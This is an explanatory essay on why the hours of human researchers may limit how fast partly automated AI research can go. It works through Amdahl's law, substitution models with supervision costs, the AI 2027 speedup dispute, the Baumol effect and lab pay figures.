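# Human Researchers as the Limiting Input in Partly Automated AI Research

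## How AI research is done and what it means to automate part of it

AI research is the work of making AI models more capable, cheaper to run or safer. For the strongest models, most of this work happens at a few companies called frontier labs, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Until a few years ago, people did nearly all of it. The labs now give a growing part of it to agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing a program or running an experiment, with little or no help. A lab with enough chips can start thousands of agents in an afternoon, but it cannot add people that quickly. Some work still requires people, either because only they can do it or because the lab lets only them do it. If everything else has to wait for that work, the speed of AI research depends on how many hours a few thousand people can put into it.

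### From an idea to a finished model

Suppose a researcher suspects that a model would get better at mathematics if its training data had more worked solutions and fewer bare answers. In a typical project, someone first has to decide that the question deserves people and chips ahead of the dozen others on the list. The team then chooses which small models to try the change on, what to compare them with, and what score would count as a success. Next, someone writes the code and gathers or generates the data. The team trains a few small models with the change and a few without it, and watches the runs for crashes.

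When the scores come in, someone has to interpret them. If mathematics scores rose and writing scores fell slightly, for example, the cause could be the new data, chance or a bug. If the result holds up, the team repeats the test at a larger size, because a gain in a small model may not carry over to a very large one. Finally, someone decides whether to include the change in the core training run, which produces the lab's next model. Such a run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), so a wrong decision can waste months of training.

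OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how the company's researchers use agents, describes the same process in general terms. People design an improvement, write evaluations to judge it, build the infrastructure to test it at scale, catch bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and merge the successful ideas into a core run. Capabilities advance when all of these steps succeed together, and a failure at any step can hold up the whole process.

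Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that starting a small experiment can be as simple as running the code, but a large one requires spreading the work over many machines and stepping in while it runs if something goes wrong. Researchers also have to work toward ambiguous goals and wait a long time to learn whether a change helped. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists both among the real-world bottlenecks that benchmark scores leave out.

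### Six phases of research work

Measuring how much of this work AI has taken over requires a list of the tasks involved. Economists who study automation usually turn to O\*NET, a US catalogue that breaks about a thousand occupations down into tasks. Its tasks for computer scientists are too broad to help much. One of them, analyzing problems and developing solutions that involve hardware and software, covers nearly everything an AI researcher does. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, attempts a finer breakdown, with more than sixty tasks sorted into six phases. OpenAI now uses those phases to classify what its researchers hand to agents.

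| Phase | What it covers, in OpenAI's summary | In the invented case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to allocate resources | Giving the question people and chips; later, adopting the change or dropping it |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | Choosing the models, the comparison and the measure of success |
| Build | Code and datasets | Writing the training code, producing the worked solutions |
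| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | Training the small models and watching for crashes |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | Finding out whether the gain is real |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | Telling the team in charge of the core run |

A phase is still too broad a unit, so Epoch AI splits "Run" into monitoring runs, keeping the hardware healthy and keeping the service to users reliable, then splits each of those into tasks. Its rule was to divide a task further whenever AI would plausibly take over the pieces at very different times. The list comes from a literature review and brainstorming, and Epoch AI calls it a first attempt. It also describes research as people do it today, and some of those tasks could disappear without being automated. For example, human teams write memos on their main findings,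 but agents may have other ways to share what they found.

Many labs divide the work more roughly in their job titles. Research scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments and allocate compute, while research engineers write and debug the code and keep the experiments running. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop held in July 2025 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank at Georgetown University. It ranks the work roughly by how hard each part looks to automate, starting with engineering, then conducting experiments, then ideas, and finally strategy. The researchers who took part in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) also expected engineering to be automated before coming up with ideas.

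### What goes into the work

Research at a lab uses three inputs. Human hours are the working time of its research staff, the people who do AI research or directly support it. Agent labor is the work AI agents do. Experiment compute is the computing power available for research experiments, excluding what the lab needs to serve its customers.

Agent labor can multiply within days because a trained model is a file, and a lab can run as many copies of it as its chips allow, day and night. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips for running models could support the equivalent of twenty million researchers, with a range from two million to two hundred million. The chips can produce on the order of ten trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments in which a language model reads and writes). On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs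 of up to eight hours, which is one human working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives twenty million, compared with the thousands of people that frontier labs employ.

That figure is an upper limit. It assumes that agents are as good as human experts and cost no more to run than today's, and that OpenAI uses all its computing power for running models on them, leaving none for customers. But a lab would not need to come close to it, since a thousandth of the central estimate would be 20,000 researchers.

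The ratio OpenAI has measured so far is much smaller, but it is growing quickly. Before June 2026, agents in its research organization ran for less total time than the people there worked. By mid-August, they ran for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every human workday. Running time is a poor measure of useful work, since an agent can spend eight hours on something a person would have dropped after one. Still, the ratio more than tripled in under three months, and no lab can triple its number of trained researchers in that time. A good researcher needs years of study and practice, the labs compete for the same people, and a new hire takes up colleagues' time before saving them any.

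Agents and experiments both run on chips, so at any given moment a lab that uses more of its chips to run agents has fewer for experiments.

### Degrees of automation

Epoch AI rates each task from 0 to 5 by how much current AI automates it. A 0 means AI adds nothing, a 1 means it is occasionally convenient, and ratings of 2 to 5 mark real differences in how the work gets done.

The code for the experiment on worked solutions could be written at any of four levels of automation. When AI helps, the researcher writes the program and an AI assistant speeds up parts of the work. When AI does the task under supervision, it writes large chunks of the code, while the researcher directs it closely, makes the decisions and fits the pieces together. When AI leads, the researcher requests the whole program in a few sentences, occasionally corrects the AI's course and approves the result. At full autonomy,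 AI writes the code with little or no human involvement.

Epoch AI concedes that its ratings are quite subjective. How much human researchers limit the work depends on how many hours of their time each degree of automation still requires, and only full autonomy brings that number close to zero. At every lower degree, people still instruct agents, answer their questions and review their work. Even if an agent writes all the code for an experiment, the job may still take an hour of a person's time. OpenAI's "automated research intern", a goal the company said in September 2026 it had reached, falls in this middle range. It carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

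*AutoResearch AI* (2026), a survey of systems that automate scientific research, gives a system only a middle grade if people routinely have to verify its output, even if it links every step from reading the literature to writing the paper. *AutoResearchClaw* (2026) presents one such end-to-end system, with seven settings that range from no human input to human approval at every stage. Its designers argue that full automation lowers quality where judgment matters, while requiring approval at every step loses the time that automation saves. They think people contribute most at a few points, such as choosing the hypothesis and reviewing the experiment's design. If that also holds for frontier labs, human hours per project could fall a long way, but the remaining hours would be the hardest to eliminate.

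A research task is unautomated if it still needs human hours, whether because agents cannot do it well enough or because the lab reserves it for people. Supervision is one such task, and automation can add to it. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that human work could shift toward checking that agents have designed and run their experiments correctly.

### The argument for a human limit

The argument is short enough to number.

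1. Some research tasks stay unautomated, at least for a time.
2. Those tasks are complements to the rest of the research, meaning that a surplus of agent labor elsewhere cannot easily make up for a shortage of them.
3. The human hours available for them grow slowly, while agent labor grows fast.
4. So those hours become the binding input, the one whose increase would raise research output most.

OpenAI similarly expects that, as automation progresses, the least automatable tasks will take a larger share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks.

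Some tasks stay with people partly because labs choose to keep them there. At OpenAI, people still set the research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system. In November 2026 the company still called humans "central to AI development", as Udinmwen reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Its long-term aim has moved in the same direction. In the fall of 2025 OpenAI wanted a system that could do research on its own by March 2028. The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* (2026) describes a later post in which the company's leaders wrote of people and machines working in "tandem". Better models alone do not make a lab hand over a task it keeps for people on purpose, but competition might. Toner and colleagues expect competition to push labs to automate as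 fast as they can, even where they dislike the effects.

It is much harder to judge whether agents will remain unable to do certain tasks. Some workshop participants thought that bottlenecks would soon disappear, because faster research also speeds up the automation of the remaining tasks. On another view, which Toner and colleagues call the expanding pie, researchers keep finding that further progress needs new kinds of contribution that AI cannot yet make, so people stay central even if progress is very fast. The workshop did not settle the question, and its organizers doubt that new data will settle it in advance, because each camp can explain away evidence that seems to favor the other.

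The claim about complements rests on Amdahl's law, an idea from computer science. When a process has several parts, speeding up only some of them helps less and less, because the others come to take most of the time. How far this applies to research depends on how well plentiful agents can substitute for scarce human judgment. A lab short of people who can pick the two best ideas out of twenty could have agents test all twenty, which would save human hours but use a great deal of experiment compute.

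Whether human researchers are the limiting input also depends on compute. If chips run short before people do, compute would be the limiting input, and another thousand researchers would mostly be waiting for chips. OpenAI names compute as a second factor that limits progress, one that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### The software intelligence explosion

A software intelligence explosion is a very rapid and accelerating advance in AI that comes from better software, without more or better chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) starts the process once AI can do every task in AI research. It argues that a lab could shortly afterwards run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. They would improve the software, which would allow more and better automated researchers on the same hardware, and the cycle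 would repeat. Chan, Winter and colleagues describe the same loop and expect it could compress years of progress into months or less.

The human limit matters to this hypothesis because the loop cannot run much faster than people work as long as any essential task depends on them. Chan, Winter and colleagues count hard-to-automate tasks among four frictions that could slow the loop, along with diminishing returns to research, limits on compute and data, and processes that take time, such as long training runs. They think hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent an explosion if automation advances quickly enough. They add that the evidence for this is indirect, and that data are lacking on which tasks will stay hard to automate and how much those tasks would slow progress.

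## How a fixed number of human hours limits research output

Suppose a lab's researchers work 1,000 hours a week, half on writing and running code and half on other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. Agents then take over all the coding, so cheaply that the lab can have as much code as it wants. Research might now go four times as fast, twice as fast, or no faster, depending on where the 500 freed hours go and how well extra code can make up for a shortage of the other work. A simple mathematical model is enough to calculate the speedup.

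### Tasks in fixed proportions

In a simple model, research consists of many equally important tasks. At first, people do all the tasks and divide a fixed number of hours, H, evenly among them. Each finished project requires the tasks in fixed proportions, as a bicycle requires one frame and two wheels. Extra wheels don't make more bicycles without extra frames. Similarly, the lab's output depends only on the task it does least of, relative to what each project requires.

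When agents take over a share f of the tasks, the output of those tasks becomes plentiful. If the people who used to do them keep working on them, polishing code that is already good enough, each remaining task gets as many human hours as before, and the lab finishes only as many projects as before.

If those people move to the remaining tasks instead, the same H hours have to cover only a share 1 − f of the tasks. Each of them gets 1/(1 − f) times the hours it used to have, and since these tasks were holding up everything else, output rises by the same factor:

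gain = 1/(1 − f)

In the example, f is 0.5 and output doubles. With 90% of the tasks automated, the gain is 10x, and with 99% it is 100x. Once agent labor is plentiful, output depends only on the share of tasks left to people, not on the number or speed of agents. Each halving of that share doubles output, whether it falls from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%. A real lab will fall between no redeployment and full redeployment, because someone who has spent ten years making training code run faster cannot simply start choosing research directions.

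Amdahl's law describes how a fixed number of human hours limits research output. It gives the speedup from N processors as 1/((1 − p) + p/N), where p is the fraction of the job that the processors can share. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to people working with agents. Agents take the place of processors, and work new enough to need human thought is the fraction that can't be shared, 1 − p. However many agents are added, the speedup stays below 1/(1 − p).

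### Tasks that can partly replace one another

Fixed proportions are an extreme case. A lab with plenty of code and few hours for analysis can run more careful experiments, whose results take less time to interpret. Economists usually describe such partial substitution with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one input replaces another:

output = (average of x^r over all tasks)^(1/r)

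Here x is the amount of each task the lab completes, and r is a negative number. The elasticity is 1/(1 − r). At r = −1, the elasticity is 0.5 and the formula is the harmonic mean, in which low values count for much more than high ones. As r falls toward minus infinity, the elasticity falls toward 0 and the formula approaches the fixed-proportions case.

If x is 1 for every task before automation, output is also 1. When agents can do a task in abundance, its x becomes very large, and because r is negative, x^r falls close to zero. The automated tasks then add almost nothing to the sum, leaving about 1 − f, the share of tasks that people still do.

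If nobody moves, each remaining task still has x = 1, so the average is 1 − f and output is (1 − f)^(1/r). If everyone moves, each remaining task has x = 1/(1 − f), and output rises to (1 − f)^(1/r − 1). Full redeployment therefore multiplies output by 1/(1 − f) for any value of r. The other factor, (1 − f)^(1/r), comes from substitution.

| How easily tasks replace one another | Half automated, nobody moves | Half automated, everyone moves | 90% automated, nobody moves | 90% automated, everyone moves |
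| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed proportions (elasticity 0) | 1x | 2x | 1x | 10x |
| r = −1 (elasticity 0.5) | 2x | 4x | 10x | 100x |
| r = −0.64 (elasticity 0.61) | 3x | 5.9x | 37x | 366x |

The figure from Amdahl's law appears twice in each half of the table, once for fixed proportions with full redeployment and once for r = −1 with no redeployment. The claim that automating half the work can at most double its speed could refer to either case. In the first case, the lab has already moved its people and needs more automation. In the second, it could double its output again by moving them.

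The elasticity of 0.61 comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers. Tadepalli, who works at the research organization GovAI, derives the same ceiling as the formula for full redeployment, but writes it in terms of the elasticity. The paper takes the value from a model of how AI might automate the whole economy, and the range around it runs from 0 to 0.83. Across that range, the ceiling lies between 2x and 59x with half the tasks automated, and between 10x and more than 700,000x with 90% automated. The formula can therefore do little to pin down the ceiling until someone measures the elasticity inside a lab.

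At an elasticity of 1, a fixed number of human hours no longer caps research output. *Is Automating AI Research Enough for a Growth Explosion?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2025) models effective research labor as L^(1 − f) × AI^f, where L is human labor, AI is agent labor, and f is the share of tasks automated. With half the tasks automated, 100 times as much agent labor gives 10 times the effective labor, and 10,000 times as much gives 100 times, with no upper limit. This result follows from the assumed elasticity, which rules out a human limit. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column on the same approach, acknowledges that the approach excludes such bottlenecks and calls them an important feature of the economics of AI, but adds that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them.

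### How many agents count as plentiful

All these ceilings assume unlimited agent labor. Tadepalli also gives a formula for limited agent labor, measured by how many human researchers the agents could replace on the tasks they can do. If r = −1 with full redeployment, as before, and half the tasks are automated, agents equivalent to ten researchers per person bring the lab to 3.6x. That is close to the ceiling of 4x, so people are clearly the binding input in this case.

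With 90% automated, the same agents raise output to only 11x, far below the ceiling of 100x, because they now have to do most of the research and there are too few of them. Adding 10% more agent labor would raise output by about 9%, while adding 10% more people would raise it by about 1%. Even a hundred researchers' worth of agents per person would yield only 55x. Automating more tasks can therefore make agents the limiting input for a while, until more or better agents make human hours the limit again. Which of the two is scarce depends on whether the number of automated tasks or the supply of agents grows faster.

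### The cost of supervision

So far we have assumed that automated tasks take no human time, but in practice people still have to supervise the agents. Let s be the supervision time for each hour of human work that agents take over. If a task used to take a person ten hours and now takes an hour of instructing and reviewing, s is 0.1.

Return to fixed proportions and suppose the lab wants to multiply its output by G. The unautomated tasks will take G × (1 − f) of its human hours, and supervision will take G × s × f. Together they can use up all the hours but no more, so the two amounts must add up to 1. Solving for G gives

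gain = 1/((1 − f) + s × f)

With f = 0.9 and s = 0.1, the denominator is 0.10 + 0.09, and the gain is about 5.3x instead of 10x. People now spend nearly half their time supervising. Further automation helps less and less. At f = 0.99 the gain is 9.2x, compared with 100x under the simple formula. The formula that includes supervision is Amdahl's full formula with 1/s in place of the number of processors. An agent that needs six minutes of attention for each hour of work it takes over makes people ten times faster at that work, however quickly the agent runs.

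Easier substitution does not remove this limit. If every task takes at least s hours of someone's time for each hour it used to take, the gain cannot exceed 1/s at any negative r. At r = −1, with f = 0.9 and s = 0.1, a lab that divides its hours optimally gets a gain of 6.8x. Without supervision, the gain would be 100x, so supervision reduces the gain much more here than with fixed proportions.

A lab can get past 5.3x in two ways. Under fixed proportions, cutting s from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the gain to 6.9x, and so does raising f from 0.9 to 0.95. Agents that need less checking may therefore be worth as much as agents that can do more kinds of work. The formula treats s as one number, but it surely varies by task, and where it exceeds 1, the lab saves human time by leaving the task to a person.

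### A general model of AI in research

In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) develops a version of this argument that applies to any field, from drug design to software. In his model, the rate of progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines do, how productive they are at those tasks, and the strength of the bottlenecks between tasks, represented by a number θ that plays the same role as r above. A research organization divides a fixed budget between machines and people, at given prices, to make progress as fast as possible.

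Jones starts from a case in which machines, including microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, take a third of the budget. If they became infinitely productive at everything they already do, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25 with θ = −1. If AI does half of the machines' tasks and only that half improves in this way, the factor is 1.44.

The limit rises much further if machines also take over tasks that people now do. With infinitely productive machines, it is 4x if they take over a quarter of those tasks and 225x if they take over 90%. The formula is the same as for full redeployment, except that people's share of spending replaces the share of tasks.

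Jones fixes the budget, though, and a frontier lab cannot quickly turn money into trained researchers. When machines become almost free in this model, the organization spends the savings on hiring 50% more people. If the number of people is fixed instead, the 2.25x speedup falls to 1.5x and the 225x speedup to 150x. In both cases, a third of the final speed comes from additional people a lab might be unable to find.

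To show how strong the bottlenecks are in practice, Jones cites an earlier study, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), which estimated θ for hundreds of scientific and technological fields from how output varied with the people on a team. θ was below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field. This is better evidence than a borrowed elasticity, but the study measured how people combine with each other, and agents may combine with people differently. Jones also points out that a computer can invert in a minute a matrix that would take a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up by anything close to that factor since economists got computers.

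For a tenfold speedup at θ = −1, Jones finds that machines must take over about half of the tasks people do now, however well they do them. Beyond that point, the productivity machines need falls rapidly as they take over more tasks. If people keep 40% of their present tasks, machines must become about a hundred times as productive as they are today, and if people keep 20%, about ten times. So a lab whose agents already write excellent code gains little from improving that code and more from extending agents to tasks they cannot yet do.

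### Weak points in the assumptions

Labs can drop some tasks, such as a weekly report or the third review of a small change. If people still do a tenth of the work under fixed proportions and half of that tenth is dispensable, the ceiling doubles from 10x to 20x. Labs can't easily know in advance how much they can drop. Skipping a check does little harm on a minor experiment but could lose months on a change to the core training run. Jones expects research that is very sensitive to mistakes to have strong bottlenecks and to need extra verification, some of it by people, which makes AI's ability to check its own work especially valuable.

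AI can also make people better at the tasks they keep. A researcher who sees a good summary of two hundred past experiments may choose the next one more wisely in the same hour. If AI makes an hour of human work on those tasks twice as valuable, the gain doubles, even though the share f stays the same. There seems to be plenty of room for such improvement. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, asked eight current and former researchers and engineers at OpenAI and Google DeepMind to compare a company where everyone was as good as its best employee with one where everyone was as good as its median employee. The median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast in the first company. Eight acquaintances are a very small sample, but their answer suggests that people with better judgment can produce much more research in the same number of hours.

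In the formulas, f is a share of the work people did before automation, weighted by hours, so measuring it from current work can give the wrong answer. Once agents are cheap, a lab will give them work it would never have paid a person to do. In the lab from the beginning of this section, half the old work is automated, proportions are fixed and everyone has been redeployed. Its people still work 1,000 hours a week. If its agents do work that would take people another 9,000 hours, they do 90% of all the work, and putting 0.9 into the formula gives a gain of 10x. The true gain is 2x, because most of the agents' work is code that the lab could do without. Conversely, a survey of how people spend their time today would find no coding left to automate, and its readers might conclude that agents had contributed nothing.

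*The Novelty Bottleneck* connects this shift with Gustafson's law, the usual counterpoint to Amdahl's. Amdahl's law describes how much faster more processors can finish a fixed job, while Gustafson's describes how much more work they can do in the same time. Agents are very good at doing more work in the same time, at least for routine problems. Estimating f properly requires listing the old tasks, weighting them by the hours they took, and finding out which ones agents can do. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic has sorted its model research into 378 categories weighted by staff time but has published only totals, so outsiders cannot do the calculation.

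New tools also create new work for people. Jones cites the economist Bronwyn Hall's comment that computers transformed central tasks in particle physics, but people still do a large share of the important tasks. If the same happens in AI research, f could stop rising or even fall while agents keep improving.

The formulas don't account for experiments that have to wait for chips, although Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, found in one of their estimates that compute and research labor are strong complements. Two researchers at METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a range of possible bottlenecks, including data, compute and experiments. They did not find overwhelming evidence for any of them and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

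### The dispute over *AI 2027*

In April 2025 a group of forecasters published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating code to vastly exceeding people at every cognitive task within about a year. The supporting forecast by Kokotajlo and Lifland estimates the research speedup at each milestone. A superhuman coder would make progress in AI software 5 times as fast as people alone, a superhuman AI researcher 25 times, a superintelligent AI researcher 250 times and an artificial superintelligence 2,000 times.

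*AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* (Newman, 2025) argues that a speedup as large as the forecast 2,000x requires nearly every part of the work to get faster, including the parts that are hardest to automate. Newman calls the forecast "pricing to perfection" and notes that Amdahl's law often begins to matter at speedups as small as 2x. In the discussion below the post, Newman gives an example in which AI research consists of 200 activities, each at least 0.1% of the work, and AI gives little help with ten of them. Those ten make up at least 1% of the work, so the whole can go at most 100 times as fast.

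Kokotajlo and Lifland anticipated a version of this argument. They argue that a task's present share of researchers' time does not cap the speedup. Suppose coding and running experiments take half the time, and AI does nothing to speed them up but becomes extraordinarily good at choosing which experiments to run. Progress could then more than double, because each experiment would teach more. This reasoning is sound, and it matches the earlier point that AI can make the remaining human hours more valuable. But Newman replies that choosing experiments well is an advanced skill, which AI will probably learn long after it has learned to run them. The example therefore gives little reason to expect a large speedup while people still choose the experiments.

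Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow for bottlenecks in their estimate for the superhuman coder. They estimate that it would speed up coding about 100x but research as a whole only 5x, because people still have to analyze and discuss results, and experiments still take time to run. If coding were half the work, a strict reading of Amdahl's law would give about 2x. They get 5x by assuming that the lab uses its surplus of code to save on scarce inputs, for example through smaller experiments, fewer bugs, and concentrating computing power on the most urgent project. If half the work is automated, a gain of 5x implies an elasticity of about 0.57 in the formula for full redeployment, close to Tadepalli's 0.61. Both numbers rest largely on judgment, so the agreement is only mildly reassuring.

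In reply to Newman, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that each milestone is defined by AI's weakest relevant skill. A superhuman AI researcher must outperform the best people even at the tasks that would otherwise slow the work. In the terms used above, f has reached 1 by then, so no unautomated task remains to limit progress. Greenblatt accepted that hard-to-automate tasks could still matter at the superhuman coder stage, but argued that any later limit would have to come from compute. In *Updates from Comments on "AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law"*, Newman accepted this reading and withdrew the claim that Amdahl's law would limit progress once a milestone was reached, but still found the largest speedups hard to believe.

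Greenblatt is right about the definitions, but they only move the human limit to an earlier stage. A superhuman AI researcher takes longer to build if it has to be better than people at every essential task, and people remain essential until it exists. Kokotajlo and Lifland's central guess is that people alone would need about four years to get from the superhuman coder to the superhuman researcher, unless the coder is already a superhuman researcher. A steady 5x speedup would cut that to about ten months, and a 2x speedup to two years. They forecast about four months, partly because they expect the speedup to keep growing. Newman suggests watching whether AI speeds up a steadily wider range of research tasks, and whether those tasks need less human supervision. In the formulas, the first trend would raise f and the second would lower s.

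## Why the remaining human work becomes more expensive

The formulas above include hours and output but not money. When only part of the work speeds up, the slow part becomes more expensive. Economists call this the Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

### Musicians and factory workers

Baumol (1967), in *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth*, divides an economy into a sector where output per hour of work grows year after year, such as manufacturing, and one where it hardly grows, which includes teaching and live music. Baumol attributed the difference to the nature of the work. Someone who buys an air conditioner doesn't care how much labor went into it, so the factory can keep reducing that labor. A half-hour horn quintet takes two and a half hours of labor from its five players, and the audience would object if they tried to reduce it.

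Suppose 100 people work in such an economy. Fifty are musicians who each give one recital a week, and fifty are factory workers who each make one air conditioner a week. Everyone earns $1,000 a week. Factory productivity then rises tenfold, and factory pay rises with it to $10,000 a week, so an air conditioner still costs $1,000 in labor. But concert halls have to pay about as much as factories or lose their musicians, so a recital now costs $10,000, although it takes the same amount of work as before.

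The effect on growth depends on what people buy. If they still want one recital for every air conditioner, 91 of the 100 people have to be musicians, and the economy produces 91 of each. A tenfold gain in the factories has raised output by only 82%, and another tenfold gain would add about 9%. Growth slows toward zero because nearly everyone has moved to the sector that doesn't improve. If people instead keep spending half their income on each product, nobody changes jobs. The economy makes 500 air conditioners and 50 recitals, and music becomes a small part of what it produces. Baumol thought that large, stately houses had all but disappeared because running them took so much labor.

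### From the concert hall to the lab

In a lab, writing code is like making air conditioners, because automation lets each worker produce much more. Judgment, which includes choosing experiments, interpreting results, and deciding what goes into the next model, is more like giving a recital, which still takes about as much human time as it used to. The comparison is useful but inaccurate in two ways.

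The remaining human work in AI research becomes more expensive for a different reason than in Baumol's example of musicians, who earn more because a factory would pay them more. Automated coding doesn't give researchers a similar alternative, since agents draw no wages and a researcher who went back to writing code by hand would be competing with a very cheap program. Researchers' judgment instead becomes more valuable because plentiful code makes each decision about how to use it worth more, and because rival labs want the same people.

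Research also differs from a musical recital in how long its human work is likely to stay expensive. In a recital, the musicians' labor is the product, whereas a lab would happily replace a researcher's judgment with an agent that chose experiments equally well. Judgment is therefore likely to stay expensive only until agents learn it. The exceptions are decisions that a lab reserves for people on principle, such as whether to release a model, because a person's involvement is part of what the lab wants.

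The Baumol effect leads to three predictions for a lab, and each can come true without the others. The first is that people will spend more of their time on unautomated tasks. This is the most likely to come true, since it follows as soon as staff stop doing the tasks that agents do for them.

An hour of the remaining human work will also become more valuable, but only if the tasks are complements. If half the tasks are automated, research needs all tasks in fixed proportions, and people move all their freed time to the remaining tasks, each human hour yields twice as much research as before, as the earlier formulas showed. Once routine coding is automated, an hour spent doing it by hand is worth almost nothing, so average pay could rise or fall.

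The third prediction, that people's share of total cost will rise, is the easiest to misread. Suppose a project needs five hours of coding and five hours of judgment, in fixed proportions, and its researchers cost $200 an hour throughout.

| Stage | Cost of people | Cost of agents | People's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People do everything | $2,000 | $0 | 100% |
| Agents take over the coding at the same cost | $1,000 | $1,000 | 50% |
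| Coding by agents becomes ten times cheaper | $1,000 | $100 | 91% |
| Agents take over half the judgment at the same cost as people | $500 | $600 | 45% |
| That half becomes ten times cheaper too | $500 | $150 | 77% |

People's share falls when agents take over a task and rises when agents get cheaper at tasks they already do. Baumol's model covers only the second change, because no job in it passes from a person to a machine. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2024 paper by Benjamin Jones and X. Liu that describes the same two forces in the whole economy, where automation raises the share of income that goes to machines and better machines lower it.

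Assuming fixed proportions exaggerates how much the budget shares change. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and code becomes ten times cheaper, the lab uses about three times as much code for each hour of judgment. The ratio of its spending on code to its spending on judgment then falls to about a third of its previous level, rather than the tenth that fixed proportions would imply. At an elasticity of 1, the shares don't change. Above 1, agents take a growing share of the budget as they get cheaper, even if they take over no new tasks.

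### Growth and the slowest task

Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones (2019) applied this reasoning to the production of new ideas. In their model, people and machines each have a constant productivity at every task, and the list of automated tasks grows on a schedule set outside the model. Because the tasks are complements, bottlenecks can hold back growth even when machines do most of the work. As Charles Jones and Tonetti summarize the result, explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas, since no step then has to wait for a person.

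Jones and Tonetti make the model more realistic by letting productivity differ between tasks and change over time, and by letting new ideas speed up automation. They call the tasks "weak links" because if a process had infinite output from every task but one, its total output would equal the output of that one task.

They also apply the model to American history. Since 1950, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. But most of the benefit came from giving machines more tasks. If no more tasks had been automated after 1950, private business would have lost 87% of its later growth in total factor productivity, the growth in output that extra labor and capital don't explain. The table above suggests why. Once coding by agents costs $100 out of $1,100, making it free would save the lab only 9%. Automating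 half the judgment would save nothing at first, since a firm switches when machines and people cost the same, but the cost of that work would then start to fall.

In simulations where AI continues the historical pattern, economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If AI instead makes the whole economy automate as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, and incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. Growth accelerates in both cases because automation produces ideas that lead to more automation, but it explodes only when machines take over the last weak links, the tasks that hold back total output.

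The dates deserve much less confidence than the mechanism. To find out which tasks firms had automated in each period, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, a step they call heroic. Other accounts of their work give different numbers. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, cites output 4% higher by 2040 and an explosion that might become detectable some time after 2100. Bayesian Investor (2026), in *weak links and limits to economic growth*, describes a fastest scenario in which growth reaches 13% by 2040. Bayesian Investor considers even this too slow and expects at least 30% by then, on the view that automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine. They disagree mostly about when the last human tasks will be automated, and the history of American business offers little evidence about that.

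Jones's *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) describes the remaining human task as deciding which matrix to invert or which hypothesis to test. *AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) reports an estimate from Jones's paper that unlimited automation of all cognitive labor, about a third of the economy, would raise output by only 50%. The estimate doesn't carry over to a frontier lab, because most of the other two-thirds of the economy is not cognitive labor, while AI research consists of cognitive labor and chips.

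Agrawal and colleagues also expect human judgment to remain the hard part of science, by which they mean the ability to evaluate what actual and possible states of the world signify, including when data are sparse and goals conflict. But they assume this for a horizon of about ten years rather than derive it. Their model also has no weak links in the strict sense, because a slow stage lowers the productivity of science without capping it. The model multiplies the productivity of four stages, from generating questions to testing, so a tenfold gain in testing makes science ten times as productive however slowly people come up with questions.

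### What labs pay for people and for agents

If judgment is getting scarcer, labs should be paying more for people who have it. The best-known offers date from 2025. That June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said Meta had offered people on his team signing bonuses of $100 million. Automation probably wasn't the main reason for these offers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025, so agents were doing far less of the work when Meta made its offers. Meta may have been paying for what the researchers would be worth later. A simpler explanation is that it was trying to catch up, and the people it wanted already worked for its rivals.

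The accounts in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to sell shares to the public, cover a period of much heavier agent use. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), the company spent $3.152 billion on personnel in the first half of 2026, 486% more than a year earlier. It had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 at the end of September 2026.

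Headcount grew 5.6-fold in 21 months, while personnel expenses grew 5.9-fold in 12 months. Hiring alone can't account for the growth in expenses. If the workforce grew at a steady rate, the cost per employee slightly more than doubled in a year.

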